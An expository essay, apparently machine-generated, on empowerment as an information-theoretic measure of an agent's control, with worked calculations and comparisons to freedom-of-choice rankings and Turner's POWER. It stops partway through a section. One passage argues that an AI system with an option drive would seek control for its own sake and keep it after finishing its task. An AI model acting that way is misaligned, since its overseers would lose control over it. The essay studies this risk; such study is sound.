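# Empowerment and the drive for options: resources, status and power-seeking in people, animals and AI agents

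## The idea that agents seek options for their own sake

In research on artificial agents, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005, partly with the behaviour of living things in mind. Chimpanzees strive for rank, people and states strive for money and control, and players of the board game Othello try to keep up their "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Often they have no particular use in mind for what they gain. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the three researchers saw these as examples of striving towards situations in which one could do many different things if one wanted to. Their rule of thumb was that someone who does not know what to do should choose whatever leads to more status, power, money and control.

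*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, describes what each of these goods does for its holder. Sugar helps a bacterium survive longer, which gives it more chances to move elsewhere and reproduce. Rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Each good is a fair measure of how well its holder is doing, but only for that kind of creature. The researchers conjectured that a single quantity underlies all of them. It would have to apply to every species, and a creature would have to be able to estimate it without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of its own past. Trying to increase this quantity would give a creature some guidance during its life. Without such guidance, evolution could correct its errors only through death, which provides very little information in a small population.

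The experiments in both papers use simulated agents on grids. The chimpanzee and the bank balance are only motivating examples, which neither paper tests. Rank, money and mobility all widen what their holders can do, but that effect doesn't show why a chimpanzee or a saver pursues them.

### Agents, rewards and values

Suppose a nurse is paid at the end of each month and decides how much to save. She is an agent, which means something that perceives its situation and acts on it. Her state is her situation on payday, including her balance, the rent she owes and the condition of her car. Her actions are the things she can do, such as spending everything or saving a tenth. Her policy is the rule that determines her action in each state, such as "save a tenth, unless the car needs work", and she may follow it without being able to put it into words. Reward is a number that scores how well things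 go for her at each step, and in this example it tracks her enjoyment of what she buys. Her horizon is the number of paydays she looks ahead.

If a person gets reward only from purchases and looks one month ahead, saving is pure loss. If she looks twenty years ahead, the same reward can justify a large deposit every month. We can therefore infer little about what she cares about from the deposit alone.

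Klyubin and colleagues started from the practical complaint that designers usually have to write an artificial agent's reward by hand for each task and machine. A quantity that made sense for any agent with sensors and some means of acting would spare them that work.

Philosophers distinguish between instrumental and intrinsic value. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, defines instrumental value as value as a means to some end, and intrinsic value as value that a thing has whether or not it is also useful as a means. Intrinsic value is usually described as value "for its own sake", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* also uses. According to the Hong Kong page, money has only instrumental value, because it would be worthless if it couldn't get us other things.

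That claim is about what money is worth, but a person may want money for other reasons, like a miser who would sooner count his coins than spend them. From here on, an option drive means a psychological motive to have more options or more control for their own sake, rather than for any particular outcome. It would be a form of intrinsic motivation. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017) write in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* that intrinsically motivated people do something because they find it interesting and satisfying, whereas extrinsically motivated people do it for a separate consequence, such as a payment. An artificial agent is intrinsically motivated when it acts on a quantity it computes internally, with no external reward for the behaviour.

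Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, use the biologists' distinction between the ultimate and proximate causes of a behaviour. The ultimate cause is the behaviour's contribution to inclusive fitness, roughly the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes. The proximate cause is the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the individual, such as curiosity. Selection favours a mechanism that helps on average, but that mechanism can still reliably do harm in some circumstances, or in all of them once conditions have changed. A drive for options might therefore have spread only because options help creatures reproduce, even though the creatures that have it want options for their own sake.

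Klyubin and colleagues also allow that a creature might act this way without having any internal drive for options. If a programmer breeds simulated agents and selects the survivors by their empowerment, the agents will behave as though they were maximising empowerment, but they need not compute it or know anything about it.

### Four explanations of a savings account

Suppose the nurse steadily saves far more than her planned purchases require. She may have a general option drive, meaning that she likes being able to do more things. Money lets her do more, and a second language or a transferable qualification would please her for the same reason.

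She may instead have a specific inborn drive that happens to yield options. Money is surely too recent for evolution to have produced a drive for it, so the drive would have to be for something older, most obviously rank. On this account, the nurse wants high standing among the people she knows, and her savings raise her standing and give her options as a by-product.

A habit learned from reward would produce the same savings. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, called money the "universal generalized reinforcer". As Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) explain in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, he reasoned that money has accompanied food and other basic rewards so often that it has come to strengthen behaviour by itself. They also stress that, for Skinner, animals and people repeat what brought reward in the past rather than act in order to get a reward. On this view, the nurse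 saves because saving has been rewarded before, and she doesn't need to have a goal in mind.

Or she may reason that she will need things later and keep the money to buy them. Skinner's contemporary Edward Tolman brought expectations like these into the study of animals. When he trained rats to run a maze and then shortened it, they ran into the wall, as though they were following a map of the old layout. His rats also learned their way around without any reward, and their behaviour showed this once a reward was available. People can look much further ahead than rats. If this explanation is right, money has only instrumental value for the nurse.

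Her balance grows in all four cases, so we can tell them apart only by separating things that normally go together. In one scenario, the government announces that her currency will become worthless in a month, with no exchange for a new one. In a second, she knows exactly what she will want for the rest of her life, and a trust will pay for all of it whether or not she saves. In a third, nobody can ever learn of her savings or of anything she buys with them.

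| Explanation | The currency is about to expire | A trust covers every future want | Nobody can know of the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General option drive | Stops saving and looks for options elsewhere | Keeps saving | Keeps saving |
| Inborn drive for rank | Stops once a large balance no longer impresses anyone | Keeps saving while wealth brings respect | Stops saving |
| Habit learned from reward | Keeps saving at first; the habit then fades | Keeps saving at first; the habit then fades | Keeps saving |
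| Reasoning about means | Stops at once | Stops at once | Keeps saving |

According to Ryan and colleagues, Clark Hull, another leading behaviourist, held that learned rewards lose their force unless the basic rewards accompany them again from time to time. This is why the row for habit shows a slow fade. A behaviourist could reply that the nurse has also learned from experience to heed government announcements. The reply is fair, and it makes the speed of her reaction weaker evidence than it looks.

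The case of the trust is the one that separates a drive for options from reasoning about means, but it hardly ever occurs, because real people do not know what they will want. Someone who does not love options, but has a sensible doubt about her own future wishes, will keep many possibilities open as insurance. From outside, she will look just like someone who loves options. The 2005 rule of thumb fits her well, because it is good advice for a reasoner who does not know what to do.

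Othello seems to belong here too. Klyubin and colleagues recommend mobility because a player with more moves is better off on average, so mobility stands in for the chance of winning. A player who has found a certain win is very unlikely to pass it up to keep more moves available. The chimpanzee's pursuit of rank could come from an inborn drive for rank alone. So the examples that suggested a single drive could have quite different explanations. The usefulness of options in evolution does not help to choose between them, since selection could have produced a general drive, a set of narrow ones, or a good capacity to learn and plan. Better evidence would be a person or animal that gives something up to keep an option it knows to be useless. Even then, it might have learned to like having a choice because choice has usually helped it. Testing creatures too young to have learned this would rule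 that explanation out.

### From Harlow's monkeys to a formula

Psychologists had much the same argument over curiosity in the middle of the last century. Hull's theory, a leading one at the time, traced motivation to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. It held that animals learn a behaviour if it relieves one of these needs. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys kept working at mechanical puzzles without a reward, and he coined the term "intrinsic motivation" to describe this. Di Domenico and Ryan write that monkeys rewarded for playing with the puzzles went on to handle them less of their own accord than monkeys that had not been rewarded. Other results also conflicted with Hull's theory. Nissen found in 1930 that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, and Butler found in 1953 that monkeys would learn discrimination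 problems when the only reward was a look at their surroundings.

Hull's defenders tried the explanations available for the nurse. Some said that exploring had led animals to food often enough to become rewarding in itself. Ryan and colleagues point out that animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn any such connection, and that they are very slow to stop exploring when it leads to nothing. Others proposed new drives to explore, to look, to manipulate objects and to avoid boredom. Ryan and colleagues object that these were ad hoc and changed the meaning of "drive", since no bodily deficit lay behind them.

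The objection has some force against theories that posit separate inborn drives for rank, money and mobility. It resembles the complaint that designers must write new rewards for every task. But simplicity alone is a weak argument. Hunger and thirst are specific drives, and nobody doubts that they exist just because a single general drive would be simpler.

In *Motivation reconsidered*, the psychologist Robert White (1959) proposed a more general alternative, a motive he called effectance. It is a satisfaction in producing effects on the world and developing one's capacities, and it appears in curiosity, play and exploration. Robert Woodworth had written of the "pleasure of being a cause" in 1918, but the idea had little influence while behaviourism dominated. Effectance gives way to stronger needs, so a hungry animal looks for food before it explores. White described effectance as "what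 the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied" (quoted by Di Domenico and Ryan).

White's animal enjoys causing things, and Harlow's monkeys seem to have liked the activity of working on their puzzles. These motives are close to an option drive, but an option drive would make an agent value being able to do things, including things it never does. Empowerment likewise concerns potential influence, which Klyubin and colleagues distinguish from the change an agent actually makes. The early experiments are therefore good evidence that animals act without external reward, but weaker evidence that they care about possibilities they leave unused. Salge and colleagues draw a related distinction between formal models of intrinsic motivation. Curiosity models reward an agent according to what it has been learning along its path so far, whereas empowerment depends only on the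 futures open to the agent from its present state. Empowerment can therefore favour one state over another even when there is nothing left to learn.

A closer forerunner, which Salge and colleagues cite, is a maxim of Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." The 2005 papers added a way to calculate this. They treat the path from an agent's actions to its later perceptions as a communication channel and measure, in bits, how much information the agent could send through it. Their version of the maxim begins with "everything else being equal", so, like White's effectance, it leaves room for more pressing goals.

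The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether people and animals have an option drive or only several narrower motives that look like one from outside, and whether engineers can build such a drive into a machine. The second is what the drive would mean for AI systems that seek power. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a great many goals lead to the same means, so a system with some other goal may pursue resources and control as means to it. In principle, that system should stop pursuing them when they no longer serve its goal. A system with an option drive would seek control for its own sake, so finishing its task would give it no reason to hand any control back.

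## How empowerment measures control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's control by treating the link between its actions and its later sensor readings as a communication channel, an idea from Claude Shannon's theory of noisy lines. The message is the agent's choice of actions, and the measure is how much of that message could be recovered from the agent's own sensor a few moments later. This avoids two problems that led them to reject counting the agent's actions: several actions may have the same result, and a single action may have different results on different occasions. For example, a remote control with a hundred buttons gives no control over an unplugged television.

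### From bits to channel capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can pick out one of four equally likely possibilities, and three can pick out one of eight. In general, picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log2 N bits, where log2 N is the power to which we must raise 2 to get N. If some possibilities are more likely than others, we can often guess right, so learning the outcome gives us less information on average. This average information is the entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

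Mutual information is the amount by which our uncertainty about one thing falls when we learn another. Suppose a robot has four buttons and presses them equally often. Two turn a lamp on and two turn it off. Before we look at the lamp, we have 2 bits of uncertainty, or entropy, about which button the robot pressed. After we look, two buttons remain possible, which leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. We get the same answer if we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, because learning which button the robot pressed removes all of it. In symbols, I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where A is the action, S is what the sensor reports, H is entropy, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know A.

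Mutual information depends on how often the robot presses each button. Suppose we rewire the buttons so that three turn the lamp on and one turns it off. If the robot still presses them equally often, the lamp is on three-quarters of the time and the mutual information drops to 0.81 bits. If the robot presses the "off" button half the time, the mutual information rises to 1 bit again. This is the maximum, because a lamp with two states cannot convey more than 1 bit, and it is called the channel capacity. If the robot only ever presses one button, the mutual information is 0 bits, but the capacity is still 1 bit because it depends only on the wiring.

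Suppose there are two buttons, and each has its intended effect 90% of the time. The robot has the most control when it presses them equally often. The lamp then has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after we learn which button the robot pressed, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. The capacity would be 0.92 bits at 99% reliability and zero at 50%. Buttons that work only 10% of the time also give 0.53 bits, because the robot can press the other button and get the effect it wants 90% of the time. Adding a third button that sets the lamp at random to two reliable ones would not increase the capacity, even though its results vary.

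An agent's actions can correlate with its observations even when it controls nothing. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a robot that waves left when a dealer turns up a red card and right when the card is black. The cards stay on the table, so anyone can work out the robot's movements from them, although the robot never influenced a card. Capacity doesn't count this correlation as control, because we calculate it as though the agent chose its actions regardless of what it sees. If the robot waved without regard to the cards, nobody could work out its waves from them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, connect this with Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which we find out what a variable does by intervening on it.

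### The formula and the open grid

The definition of empowerment applies this to a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the sensor reading S that follows the last of them. For an agent that starts in state s,

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S | s) = max [ H(S | s) − H(S | Aⁿ, s) ],

where the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the action sequences. The term H(S | s) is large when the agent can bring about many different readings. The term H(S | Aⁿ, s) is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew exactly what the agent did, so subtracting it removes any variety that is due to chance. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the two ingredients as the variety of achievable outcomes and their controllability. An agent therefore has high empowerment when it has many distinguishable outcomes to choose from and can produce each of them reliably.

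Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use the equivalent form H(Aⁿ | s) − H(Aⁿ | S, s). They interpret the first term as the diversity of reachable states and the second as the agent's certainty about where it is going. This is slightly misleading, because the first term counts action sequences separately even when they lead to the same state. Subtracting the second term removes these duplicates, as it did when it reduced the robot's four buttons from 2 bits to 1.

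In a world without chance, H(S | Aⁿ, s) is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues begin with an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay where it is, and whose sensor reports its position. Four cells are one step away, eight are two steps away, and so on, so the agent can reach 1 + 4 + 8 + … + 4n = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is log2(2n² + 2n + 1), which is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 bits for two. For five steps, the 3,125 action sequences lead to only 61 cells, so empowerment is log2 61, about 5.93 bits.

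Because the measure is logarithmic, any drive built on it gives the most weight to an extra option when an agent has very few. Going from one reachable cell to two adds a whole bit, whereas going from 61 to 62 adds only 0.02 bits.

### The box and the maze

Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment for the cells around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position.

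| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent perceives the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |
| Agent does not perceive the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box limits an agent standing next to it to 58 reachable cells, or 5.86 bits, because the agent can't enter the box's cell or get round the box in time to reach the two farthest cells directly behind it. A pushable box adds possibilities, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. An agent that perceives the box can tell these outcomes apart, and near the box it can produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's.

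An agent that doesn't perceive the pushable box can still move it, but its empowerment is the same as on an empty grid. Empowerment therefore measures only the influence that an agent could perceive. Perceiving a fixed box makes no difference to empowerment, because the agent cannot change that part of its sensor reading.

The second experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). Cells with high empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance, measured along the shortest path, to all the other cells. Someone who doesn't yet know where she will have to go could therefore sensibly wait in one. She can work out a cell's empowerment by knowing only what lies within a few steps of it, whereas she would need a map of the whole maze to work out its average distance.

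The relation doesn't hold in every world, since a maze may be structured differently just beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues report that Anthony and others later found that it also held in a box-pushing world and in random networks, but it failed where the agent couldn't reach the box within its horizon. In 2013, Salge and colleagues still considered it an open question which kinds of world the relation holds in.

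### The value of a state and the behaviour of an agent

To calculate the empowerment of a cell, we need a probability distribution over action sequences, but an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't choose its actions from this distribution. On the open grid, the distribution that achieves the capacity gives each of the 61 cells the same chance of being reached, so an agent that followed it would set off in a random direction. An agent that seeks empowerment instead compares the empowerment of the cells it can get to and walks towards the best one. In the maze, it would go to a central cell, from which it can reach 46 cells, and could then stay there without visiting the others.

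The capacity is a number that describes the cell, the distribution is a means of calculating that number, and the policy is the agent's rule for moving between cells. The 2005 papers may have encouraged some confusion because they describe the distribution as the one an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensor, which is a different aim from reaching a well-placed cell. The agent in Mohamed and Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the distribution only for internal planning, and a separate method chooses its actual actions, taking the empowerment values as input. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximising behaviour to score a state, not to predict what a person in that state will do.

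Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead. Only one outcome then remains, so empowerment is log2 1, or zero bits, the lowest value it can take. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid death even though its reward doesn't include survival.

A dangerous cell may still have high empowerment. Suppose that 20 of the 61 cells an agent could reach now lie over a cliff. All the fatal routes end in the same sensor reading, so they count as one outcome. With the 41 safe cells, that makes 42 outcomes, or 5.39 bits. The agent avoids stepping off the edge because its policy compares the states it could move to, and the state after the fall has zero empowerment. This works only if the agent can foresee the danger, so a predator beyond its horizon has no effect on the calculation.

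An agent that is alive but completely paralysed has zero empowerment, just as a dead one does. Belikov proposes a more gradual version, in which an agent's movements become less reliable as its energy runs low. Its empowerment would then decline before it died, which would give it a reason to recharge in time.

### What the designer still has to choose

The same formula applies to every agent, but someone has to choose which sensors and actions to include and how many steps to look ahead.

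Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning the page of a book with the left or right hand. If the sensor reports only which page is visible, both actions have the same result. If it also reports what the hands feel, the results differ. On the open grid, changing the sensor changes five-step empowerment, even though the agent and its powers over the grid stay the same. Empowerment is 1 bit with a sensor that reports only whether the agent has ended up north of its starting point, and 5.93 bits with a position sensor. If the sensor also records every action the agent has taken, all 3,125 sequences become distinguishable, and empowerment is 11.61 bits everywhere.

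In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer also chooses which parts of the future state count, by supplying a matrix that selects them.

A limited sensor limits empowerment. In the second of the 2005 papers, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, which showed the rough direction of a signal source. Such a sensor can hold at most log2 16 = 4 bits. They evolved the agent's set of movements to maximize its four-step empowerment. Near the source, the agent reached 4 bits. From starting points at least 20 cells away, it reached only 2.81 bits, because it couldn't travel far enough in four steps to change the source's direction much. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent had 4 bits at all six starting points they tried.

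An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to prefer one place to another when every place has the same empowerment. A long horizon can cause this. An agent that looks one step ahead in a 100-cell maze considers only the walls directly beside it. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach every cell from every other, so each cell has an empowerment of log2 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who had to intervene in the Trojan War through beings of limited knowledge and power. Empowerment can guide an agent only if the agent's abilities are limited, and they regard how to choose the right limits as an unsolved problem.

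A short horizon can also miss control that depends on a combination of actions. Belikov's example has two steps, with a choice of 0 or 1 at each. The sensor reports nothing informative until the end, when it shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they were the same. If the agent chooses at random and doesn't remember its first choice, neither action on its own carries any information about the next reading, but the two together carry 1 bit about the final one.

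Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose two rooms are identical except that the "on" and "off" buttons have swapped places. An agent that can't tell which room it is in has no control over the lamp, but it would have 1 bit of control if it could. Salge and colleagues cite a proof by Capdepuy that an agent's average empowerment never falls when it can tell more situations apart.

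Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes all n actions in advance (the open-loop case). In the closed-loop case, the agent can react to what it sees on the way. Suppose a switch reverses the state of a lamp 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. An agent that has two steps and chooses both in advance can turn the lamp on at most 90% of the time, because a second press would usually turn it off again. If the agent can look after the first press and try again only if necessary, it succeeds 99% of the time.

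Closed-loop empowerment cannot be lower than open-loop empowerment, since an agent can always ignore what it sees. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* calculates the closed-loop value from directed information, a version of mutual information that allows for feedback. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would make little difference in most settings and require much more computation.

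None of these decisions involves judging how valuable an outcome is. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an animal living in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, whether or not the flash is useful. Rival measures of options do include goals.

### Calculating it in small worlds and large ones

Without noise, we can calculate empowerment by counting the outcomes. With noise, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which looks for the best distribution over actions. It starts by giving all actions the same probability, then calculates how much each action's results differ from the agent's average results. It raises the probability of actions with distinctive results, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats the process until the estimate of the capacity hardly changes.

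For the lamp with three "on" buttons and one "off" button, the algorithm starts by giving each button a probability of 1/4, so the lamp goes off a quarter of the time. The "off" button scores log2 4 = 2 bits for distinctiveness, and each "on" button scores log2(4/3), about 0.42 bits. The algorithm multiplies each button's probability by 2 to the power of its score, which is 4 for "off" and 4/3 for "on", then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the "off" button a probability of 1/2 and each "on" button 1/6. These are the best probabilities, found here in one round, though noisy cases usually take many rounds.

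The algorithm can be impractical because it has to go through every action sequence and every outcome. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, almost 10 million of ten steps, and about 95 trillion of twenty. If the sensor is a camera, the number of possible readings is also too large to go through. Salge and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to keep only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from them.

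Mohamed and Rezende avoid the enumeration by turning the calculation into a guessing game. A neural network, the decoder, sees the state where the agent started and the state where it ended, and tries to guess what the agent did in between. If good guesses are possible, the actions must have left a recognisable mark on the world. The method relies on an inequality:

I(Aⁿ; S | s) ≥ H(Aⁿ | s) + average of log2 q(aⁿ | s, s′),

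where s′ is the final state and q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took. The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. A worse decoder gives a lower estimate.

With the robot's original four buttons, the true value is 1 bit. Given the lamp's state, the decoder should assign a probability of 1/2 to each of the two possible buttons, and the inequality then yields 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the decoder wrongly assigns them 90% and 10%, the estimate drops to 0.26 bits, although the robot's control hasn't changed.

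Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder on records of what the agent did and where it ended up, and shifting the action distribution towards sequences that the decoder can identify. The method needs only samples of the world's behaviour, not its transition probabilities. They also limit the entropy of the action distribution, because the optimum may otherwise grow without bound. Finally, they train a network to output the empowerment of a state directly. They report that the resulting behaviour matched that of the exact calculation where they could carry it out. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee such a match on larger problems. A low estimate may mean that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor, and the final network can overestimate or underestimate empowerment.

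Empowerment can be infinite when movements are continuous. An agent that can choose any position on a line and perceive it with perfect accuracy can encode an unlimited message in the decimal places. To keep empowerment finite, Belikov suggests restricting the range of actions and adding noise, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the observations. The number of bits then depends on how much noise the designer adds. For the simplest such channel, with bell-shaped noise of variance N and a limit P on the variance of the signal, the capacity is ½ log2(1 + P/N). This is 3.33 bits when P is a hundred times N, and 4.32 bits if we halve the typical size of the noise. In continuous worlds, comparisons between states are therefore more meaningful than the number of bits on its own.

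### Effective empowerment

Many researchers now estimate effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about later states under the policy it actually follows. This does not require searching for the best action distribution. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes effective empowerment as a computationally tractable alternative to the original definition.

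In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) define effective empowerment as the mutual information between a single action and a future state, averaged over the situations the agent gets into. The future state is the one at a random moment after the action, with near moments more likely than distant ones, and the agent follows its usual policy until then. This definition uses the underlying state of the world, whereas the 2005 papers deliberately used only what the agent perceives.

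As Belikov notes, effective empowerment, the information under an agent's own policy, can never exceed the capacity of the same channel. The gap can be as large as the capacity. A robot that always turns its lamp on has an effective empowerment of zero, even though it could turn the lamp off at any time. The same is true of any agent that always takes the same action in the same state, however capable it is, because the state fully determines the action. Low effective empowerment can therefore mean either that the agent has little control over the world or that it doesn't use the control it has.

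Effective empowerment leaves out options that an agent never uses, which is a serious loss for the study of an option drive. Suppose the nurse with the large savings spends exactly the same amount every month. Her capacity includes everything the money would let her do, but her effective empowerment over spending is zero, and would stay zero if her savings doubled. The advantage is that researchers can estimate effective empowerment from a record of behaviour, without trying out everything the agent might have done.

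To make such estimates from text, Song and colleagues train neural networks to pick out the later observation that followed a given moment from among observations taken from other runs. One score uses the observation at that moment and the agent's action, and another uses the observation alone. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. The training objective behind each score is a lower bound on mutual information, but their difference is not, and it can be biased when the number of false alternatives is limited. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Song and colleagues also calculated effective empowerment directly, and its rank correlations with the estimates were between 0.80 and 0.94. The estimates therefore put states in roughly the right order of effective empowerment, but the comparison doesn't measure how far those values lie below capacity.

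## Having many options, having good options and reaching goals

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first has a light dial with 1,000 settings, which the agent can tell apart, but no one, including the agent, cares which it picks. The second has three doors, which lead to food, water and the exit. In either room the agent gets one choice and can't change it. Its empowerment is log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, in the first room and log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, in the second, so an agent that seeks empowerment will choose the room with the dial.

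Most people would say that the doors give the agent more control over anything that matters. Empowerment doesn't measure whether outcomes matter, though a designer could give the two rooms equal empowerment by limiting the agent's eyes to three levels of brightness. Natural selection may have done something similar in animals, whose senses presumably favour what affects their survival. But a designer who limits the sensor this way has already decided that the finer differences between the dial's settings are unimportant. Several other measures of options and power make that decision explicit by specifying what the agent might want.

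### Counting options

Economists who study freedom of choice compare sets of options from which a person will pick one. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such comparisons:

- Two sets that contain one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
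- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

Together these imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more options. Food alone ranks equal to water alone, so adding the exit to both leaves them equal. We can swap options this way to turn any set into any other of the same size without changing its rank. Food and water together rank above food alone, so all three doors rank above food and the exit. In the same way, every larger set ranks above every smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called simple counting "naive".

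In a world without chance, empowerment ranks the rooms in the same way. Any defence of the axioms, or objection to them, therefore applies to empowerment too.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that freedom depends on how good the options are, so three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones. By the same reasoning, someone with only food is freer than someone with only a dial stuck at setting 417. A defender of counting can reply that neither person has any freedom, although one is better off. That seems fair for single options, but it doesn't address the axiom about adding options, which causes the trouble with the whole dial. The axiom implies that setting 418 adds as much freedom to a set containing only setting 417 as it adds to a set containing only the food door, even though the two settings look almost the same. Counting therefore ignores how much the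 options differ as well as how good they are.

Sen and others also distinguished between the instrumental and the intrinsic value of freedom. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, describes Pattanaik and Xu's ranking as capturing an intrinsic aspect. The economist David Kreps had already analysed an instrumental one in 1979. In his model, a person chooses a menu now and an option from it later, when her tastes may be different. One of his axioms is that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. The other is that if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown. He proved that a person who satisfies both axioms ranks menus as though she had several possible future tastes and valued each menu M by

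V(M) = Σᵢ max uᵢ(x),

where the maximum is over the options x in M, and uᵢ(x) is the value of x under taste i, weighted by how likely that taste is. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, build their own framework for ranking options on this theorem.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance she will want food, a 30% chance she will want water and a 20% chance she will want the exit. If getting what she wants is worth 1, the food door alone is worth 0.5, the food and water doors together are worth 0.8, and all three doors are worth 1. The dial is worth nothing, however many settings it has. If she learns that she will want food, the food door alone is worth 1 and the other doors add nothing.

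Counting options is a special case of Kreps's formula. If she expects to want exactly one setting of the dial, and thinks each setting is equally likely to be the one, the value of a set of settings is proportional to their number. We therefore can't tell from her choice of menus whether she wants options for their own sake or only as insurance. The nurse's savings posed the same problem.

### POWER as average success

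Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply a similar kind of averaging to agents that act over many steps. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest total reward that an agent could expect from state s if it pursued that goal, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for more far-sighted agents. POWER is then

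POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a typical reward per step.

In both rooms the agent keeps whatever it chooses, so POWER is the average reward of the best available outcome. Suppose we draw each outcome's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of k draws is k/(k + 1) on average, which gives 0.75 for the doors and 0.999 for the dial. The dial still scores higher, because a thousand draws will almost certainly include an excellent one, but the difference is much smaller than it was in bits. Going from 500 settings to 1,000 adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.001 to POWER.

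Now suppose that we draw rewards only for food, water and the exit, and that the dial's settings always get zero. POWER is still 0.75 for the doors, but it drops to zero for the dial. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward is for being in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Their theorems concern what most reward functions favour, but that also involves treating the dial's settings as possible goals like any others.

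Turner and colleagues say that POWER matches intuition in some situations where empowerment doesn't. The dial is one of these only if we supply suitable goals. POWER has the clear advantage of depending on whether the agent can keep what it reaches. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place. If it can stay in either place, its POWER is 2/3 with uniformly drawn rewards. If it has to come straight back after every visit to the neighbouring place, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. Its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, at any horizon, because it can always arrange to end up in either place.

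POWER has the same problem with far-sighted agents that empowerment has with long horizons. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move reliably between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. If a corridor joined our two rooms, an agent with a γ of 0.99 would have almost the same POWER in both, until it touched the dial or went through a door.

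### Keeping paths open and using them

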